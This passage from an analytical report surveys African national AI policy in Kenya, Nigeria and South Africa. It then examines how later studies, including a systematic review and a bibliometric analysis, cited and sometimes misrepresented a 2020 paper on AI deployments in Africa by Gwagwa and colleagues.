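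Iluobe and Selvan studied a sample of 13 countries, which includes South Africa, whose government has withdrawn its draft policy, but not Mauritius. Removing South Africa and adding Mauritius keeps the total at 13. The true figure is probably higher, since the sample also leaves out countries such as Algeria. Even so, Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the overwhelming majority of African states have no national AI strategy or framework. In 2020, Gwagwa and colleagues similarly found that the "vast majority" had no dedicated AI policy.

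### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Three of Africa's largest technology markets have tried to write AI rules, but none had a dedicated AI law in early December 2026.

Kenya came closest, with an Artificial Intelligence Bill sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. It would have created an AI Commissioner with powers to register and audit systems and investigate complaints. Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the bill as partly modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The bill sorted systems into four levels of risk and placed most of the duties on high-risk uses in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. These duties could have covered software that decides who gets a loan, so the bill addressed the kind of harm that Gwagwa and colleagues feared for women.

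The Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the AI bill in October. It objected to fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings or a percentage of turnover, prison terms of up to two years, and heavy compliance duties (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee feared that these would drive out local developers, many of whom work in small startups that adapt open-source tools. The bill would have let startups test products under supervision, but they would still have faced the penalties. In December the committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Until then, Kenyans must rely mainly on the 2019 Data Protection Act, which has some provisions on automated decisions.

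Nigeria also relies on data protection law. In allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an opinion piece from June, Godwin Agaba Ochube argued that the country's 2023 act governs what happens to data but largely leaves out profiling, bias and discriminatory results. He slightly overstates the gap, because the act does give people some protection against decisions made solely by automated means. But people must claim that protection themselves, and someone who gets a worse loan offer than a neighbour may not know to do so, because they may never learn that an algorithm was the reason.

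In July, the newspaper THISDAY ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), about a broader digital law. Two months later, in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), Glory Chidera Madueke still described Nigeria's AI rules as unfinished. In May, the government had already launched GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and other languages. Its makers included Meta and Nigeria's national AI and robotics centre, which Gwagwa and colleagues had listed as newly opened in November 2020. GovGuide shows that a government can offer AI in local languages without an AI law, though Nigeria had help from a large foreign company.

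South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which attributes the references to AI. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, as SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the text, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

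Van Rooyen (2026) writes in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft is due before the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. March 2027 will be almost eight years after South Africa set up the commission that Gwagwa and colleagues listed. The withdrawal also created confusion about what the country had adopted. The Cabinet had only approved the withdrawn draft for comment, but Agbeyangi and Lukose write that it adopted the draft in 2026.

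### Money, duties and implementation

A strategy that mentions women, languages and jobs needs funding or an enforceable duty to make a difference to them, and there is little sign of either.

Agbeyangi and Lukose, citing the OECD, report that African governments spend little of their national budgets on AI innovation, with a few exceptions such as a South African "grand challenge". The finding doesn't cover spending on women or languages specifically, some of which may come from education or culture budgets. But a government that spends little on AI overall is unlikely to pay for much speech data in minority languages. The withdrawn South African draft included plans to digitise marginalised knowledge and to use AI in the country's indigenous languages, but those plans now depend on how the draft is rewritten.

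Employment has received more attention, at least in policy documents. Iluobe and Selvan read the 13 national documents and the African Union's strategy, along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. Kenya's strategy treats labour displacement, data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems for government. Where other strategies discuss risk, they mostly cover disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Few discuss dependence on foreign technology or the concentration of power in a few companies in any detail. Gwagwa and colleagues raised both subjects in 2020, describing foreign ownership of African technology firms and quoting UNESCO's draft on monopolies.

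All 13 countries scored "high" for their emphasis on development. Their scores for attention to safety varied much more:

- Nigeria and Morocco scored high.
- Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda scored medium to high, and South Africa medium.
- Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low.

These scores depend on the judgement of two readers, who report no test of whether others would agree. They also measure what governments wrote, which can give a misleading picture of their priorities. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. The study had no separate score for women or languages. It rated how specific each document was about implementation, monitoring and enforcement, but 12 of the 13 received the same rating, "substantive", which makes it hard to tell a workable plan from a detailed list of aims.

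Iluobe and Selvan consider the explanation that poor countries treat AI safety as a luxury and put health, schools and electricity first. They accept part of it but argue that surveillance, disinformation and job losses are already happening, and that infrastructure choices are hard to reverse. They want governments to pay more attention to long-term risks and take part in international talks on safety. Their evidence that governments say little about these risks cannot show that saying more would protect anyone, especially where officials lack the staff to enforce existing rules.

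In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) reviewed laws and policies in 12 African countries, using UNESCO's recommendation as their framework. They found that many AI policies were emerging without much thought about whether they were feasible or suited local conditions. They warn that treating AI as wholly exceptional can duplicate the work of existing regulators and make officials more dependent on consultants.

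They recommend starting with rules that already work. Some banks must already follow procedures for managing the models they use, and some laws on electronic transactions cover accountability and human oversight. A central bank could use such procedures to make lenders compare refusals and repayments between men and women. This would provide the evidence missing from the 2020 paper's argument about credit, without requiring a new AI commissioner. It would work only if the rules also covered lending apps, and it would not help women who never apply because they have no identity papers.

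## How the paper has been cited, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have cited the paper in work on design, ethics and policy. Some repeat its arguments, while others attribute claims to it that it does not make.

### Citation counts and other uses

No current citation count could be found. Exaly, a website that ranks academic papers, listed 19 citations for the paper on an undated page that was online by May 2024. The paper ranked third in Exaly's list for *The African Journal of Information and Communication*, behind two cybersecurity articles from 2022 with 28 and 20 citations. A database that also covered reports and theses would probably have listed more citations.

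The paper has also circulated outside academic journals. The West African think tank WATHI reproduces extracts from it online, as its open licence allows. Episode 3 of *Becoming Data*, a podcast from the American research institute Data & Society, lists the paper among its references but dates it eleven months too early. Title searches found no government or United Nations document that cites the paper, and no author who disputes its argument.

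### Three papers and first place

CcHub Design Lab's *Bibliometric Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Publications in Africa* (2023) named Gwagwa and Rutenberg the most prolific co-authors in the field. The Kigali-based lab, part of the technology centre Co-creation Hub, used the research tools Scite and Elicit to collect 229 papers published from 1984 to 2023.

Gwagwa and Rutenberg ranked first with three papers each, two of which they wrote together: the 2020 paper and one on how AI could help Africa adapt to climate change. Only four people in the sample had co-authored more than one paper, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much anyone contributed to the field.

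The sample is also unreliable. It leaves out at least two works that Gwagwa co-wrote in 2021 and 2022. Other researchers found 1,646 publications on AI in Africa in Scopus, a large academic database, so the lab's 229 papers were probably a small part of the field. Some of the 229 were not about Africa. The lab's list of most cited papers includes one on AI in civil engineering and another on a variant of the Covid-19 virus. The 2020 paper is not on that list.

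The lab identified the authors' countries for only 98 papers, and its figures for these conflict. It reports that 63 papers had authors based only outside Africa and 13 had authors both inside and outside, so 76 papers had at least one author outside Africa. But in its tables, which cover all 28 countries it identified, the countries outside Africa account for only 25 papers in total. The finding that most authors worked outside Africa may be right, but the lab's figures are too inconsistent to establish it.

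### What Gwagwa and Rutenberg wrote next

Gwagwa's next work, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2021), kept the broad view of the 2020 paper. Gwagwa, Kachidza and colleagues describe AI's development on the continent as uneven and want African innovators, policymakers, social movements and universities to become more involved. The 2020 paper was addressed to a narrower group, mainly policymakers.

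The 2020 paper had already drawn on work by two of Gwagwa's new co-authors. It took one of its two lists of risks from a white paper that Matthew Smith of the IDRC had co-written. Its account of African languages relied on the Masakhane paper, which Kathleen Siminyu, regional coordinator of the AI4D Africa programme, had helped write.

Gwagwa also co-wrote a "road map" for research on responsible AI in African countries, with agriculture as its case study. The 2020 paper had discussed farming as part of its argument about labour, where the main question was whether robots would replace farm workers. The road map gave agriculture its own research programme. The paper on climate change also expanded on a subject from the 2020 paper, which had briefly suggested that AI could help predict floods and droughts.

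In *AI in Africa* (2021), Rutenberg continued the 2020 paper's interest in who controls the technology. Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg examined who was developing AI systems on the continent and why. They argue that Africa's geography, cultures and politics are making technology develop differently there than in other regions. The 2020 paper had similarly concluded that the "unique characteristics of the continent" would largely determine the course of AI there, but *AI in Africa* gave more attention to the people and organisations behind the systems.

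### Ubuntu and an objection to it

The biggest change came in 2022, when Gwagwa and others published an article on Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition often summed up as "a person is a person through other people." Gwagwa's summary of the article, *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (2022), presents it as a work of normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act.

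"Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa" does not discuss Ubuntu, but it quotes the African Union's cybersecurity experts, who said in December 2019 that Africans needed to articulate their own philosophy and ethics for AI. Gwagwa and co-authors do not propose such a philosophy. They ask policymakers to attend to women, languages and work, but do not say which ethical theory should guide policy when those aims conflict.

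Ubuntu may not settle such conflicts either. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, quotes the 2022 article's list of Ubuntu's ideals, "solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus", and calls such descriptions generic. Solidarity has many meanings, and Yilma sees little evidence that it is a specifically African value. In a decision about credit, for example, solidarity could mean lending to a woman with no bank records because the community should share the risk, or refusing the loan to protect other members' savings.

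Yilma also looked for Ubuntu in five national AI strategies and in continental initiatives, including the African Union's strategy. Among the national strategies, only Benin's expressed a distinctly African ethical perspective, and it included Ubuntu only indirectly, without explaining how it would apply to AI. This shows that officials had taken up little of what scholars were recommending. It does not prove that Ubuntu is unusable, since governments may not have worked out the details yet.

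UNESCO went somewhat further in its 2021 recommendation, which includes the value of "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". A member of the drafting group later wrote that this was meant to incorporate Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism. According to Yilma, six of the group's 24 members came from Africa. This gives some support to the claim in the 2020 paper that UNESCO's process was more open to Africans than other global discussions. Yilma's objection to the 2022 article and similar work on Ubuntu does not apply to the 2020 paper's argument.

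### What later authors cite the paper for

This section compares citations in four works: a 2023 Springer book chapter on responsible AI in Africa; an essay by Adamu and Nkwo (2023), in *AI in Africa. Preliminary Notes on Design and Adoption*; the July 2026 policy study by Iluobe and Selvan; and a systematic review by Moletsane (2026), in *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*. Because these works are a selection, percentages based on them would not represent all citations of the paper.

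| Citing work | Claim | What the 2020 paper contains | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moletsane | The Global North dominates AI governance, which limits African influence | Criticism of global forums that left out Africans | Accurate |
| Iluobe and Selvan | Disinformation, bias, surveillance and job losses are already emerging in Africa | Reports of surveillance, warnings about bias and jobs, nothing on disinformation | Partly accurate |
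| Iluobe and Selvan | Risks from technological dependence and lock-in are building up | Concern about foreign ownership and design, nothing on lock-in | Partly accurate |
| Moletsane | African innovations address poor internet access, informal economies, rural services and languages | A strong example for languages, weaker ones for the rest | Partly accurate |
| Springer chapter | The concept of responsible AI has received much attention | A discussion of inclusion and risk that does not use the term | General background |
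| Moletsane | Inclusive governance needs governments, universities, industry and civil society | A call for better policymaking | Not supported as stated |
| Moletsane | Unequal partnerships leave African institutions supplying data, with little say over research | No analysis of research partnerships | Not supported |
| Adamu and Nkwo | "Artificial general intelligent systems" have disrupted healthcare worldwide | A few mentions of health, none of such systems | Not supported |

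Adamu and Nkwo make the clearest mistake. They cite the 2020 paper for the claim that artificial general intelligence has changed healthcare worldwide, and write that it lets patients and health workers reach services from home through mobile apps, voice prompts and personalised notifications. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and the paper describes no such system. Its health examples are mostly brief references to uses such as diagnostic tests at the point of care. Adamu and Nkwo may have meant AI in general, but the paper has no evidence on how that changed healthcare worldwide either.

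The Springer chapter cites the paper with three other works to show that responsible AI had attracted attention. The citation does little harm because the claim would be just as true without it, but a reader who looked up the paper for a definition of responsible AI would not find one.

Iluobe and Selvan use the paper more substantially, citing it with a 2025 study for a list of harms "already emerging in African contexts". The 2025 study covers electoral disinformation, including doctored audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, so the two works together support more of the list than the 2020 paper could alone. On surveillance, the 2020 paper only briefly mentions Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

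On bias and jobs, the citation presents a warning as an observation. The 2020 paper documents no case of an algorithm refusing an African woman credit or of AI replacing an African worker. Both harms may well have occurred by 2026, and the paper can be cited to explain why someone expected them, but evidence that they happened has to come from elsewhere.

The second citation in Iluobe and Selvan has a similar problem. They cite the 2020 paper when saying that risks from technological dependence and "governance lock-in" are building up now. Dependence is a fair reading of the paper's concern about foreign companies. Lock-in is a further claim, that early choices about technology or rules become hard to reverse. For example, a ministry that stored its records in one foreign company's system might find that moving them cost more than staying. The 2020 paper does not examine such costs.

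### Moletsane's systematic review

The 2020 paper is used most prominently in Moletsane's systematic review of Africa's part in inclusive AI, as one of the 18 works reviewed. A systematic review is supposed to follow a search that others can repeat. Moletsane searched Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar for work from 2018 to 2025, found 156 records and added 12 from other sources. After removing 32 duplicates, Moletsane excluded 92 of the remaining 136 at the first screening and 26 more after reading the full texts.

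The starting number of 168 records is surprisingly low. The main search combined AI and Africa with any of six common words, including "governance", "ethics" and "representation", and Google Scholar alone would normally return thousands of results for that. Moletsane may have taken only the first pages of results or applied a filter, but does not report doing either. Without that information, another researcher could not reproduce the list or learn what was missing from it.

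Moletsane lists "methodological transparency" among the criteria for judging the studies but publishes no scores. The 2020 paper passed, although it names no databases or search terms. Its inclusion among the 18 studies therefore shows that Moletsane thought it relevant and good enough to use, but does not independently confirm its claims.

The review's table of included studies wrongly gives the paper's geographical focus as Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda and the African Union. The 2020 paper draws many of its examples from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda and Ethiopia, none of which is on that list. It mentions Benin only once, among countries with data protection laws.

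The list almost certainly belongs to Yilma, whose article is in the row above with the same countries. Yilma studied the five African strategies available in English, which came from Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere in the table. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of facial analysis software used photographs of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Moletsane's table lists these six countries for that study and for the 2022 commentary by Abeba Birhane in the row above. The most likely explanation is a copying mistake, because Moletsane entered the data into a spreadsheet by hand.

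Moletsane concludes that South Africa was the most frequently represented country, followed by Rwanda, but Rwanda appears more often than South Africa in the review's table, with or without these mistakes. In the table as published, Rwanda appears in eight rows and South Africa in four. Without the two lists that seem to be copies, Rwanda appears in six and South Africa in three.

A second table sorts the studies by theme, but it includes two works that are not among the 18 and leaves out five that are. It lists the 2020 paper under ethics and governance, while the first table describes the paper's contribution largely by repeating its title. Neither table connects the paper with women or work, two of its three main subjects. Someone who knew the paper only through this review would think it was mainly about who makes the rules for AI.

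Moletsane cites the paper in six sentences of the text. Two of them accurately point out the Global North's influence on governance, though the evidence behind the point is thin. The 2020 paper's main example was the 2019 Global Forum on AI for Humanity, sourced to a blog post by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. The forum's guest list is good evidence about that event, but not about how much influence Africans had over AI rules in general. Gwagwa et al. themselves described UNESCO's process as more inclusive.

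A third sentence cites the paper for the claim that African researchers and developers have built systems suited to local conditions. Masakhane is a good example for languages. The paper's other examples fit less well, since the experiments with AI on mobile phones took place in Google's laboratory in Accra and Uber is an American company. A fourth sentence cites the paper only as background for the general claim that inclusive AI depends on several conditions at once.

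The remaining two sentences go beyond the paper. In one, Moletsane writes that inclusive governance requires governments, universities, industry and civil society to take an active part. This is closer to a 2021 report in which Gwagwa, Kachidza and colleagues call for a similar group to be involved, but Moletsane does not cite that report. In the other, Moletsane writes that international collaborations often use African institutions to supply data and local knowledge but give them little influence over research and funding. Moletsane also cites a 2025 article on data science partnerships in Africa, which may support this claim. The 2020 paper came from such a partnership but does not examine how partners divide money or decisions.
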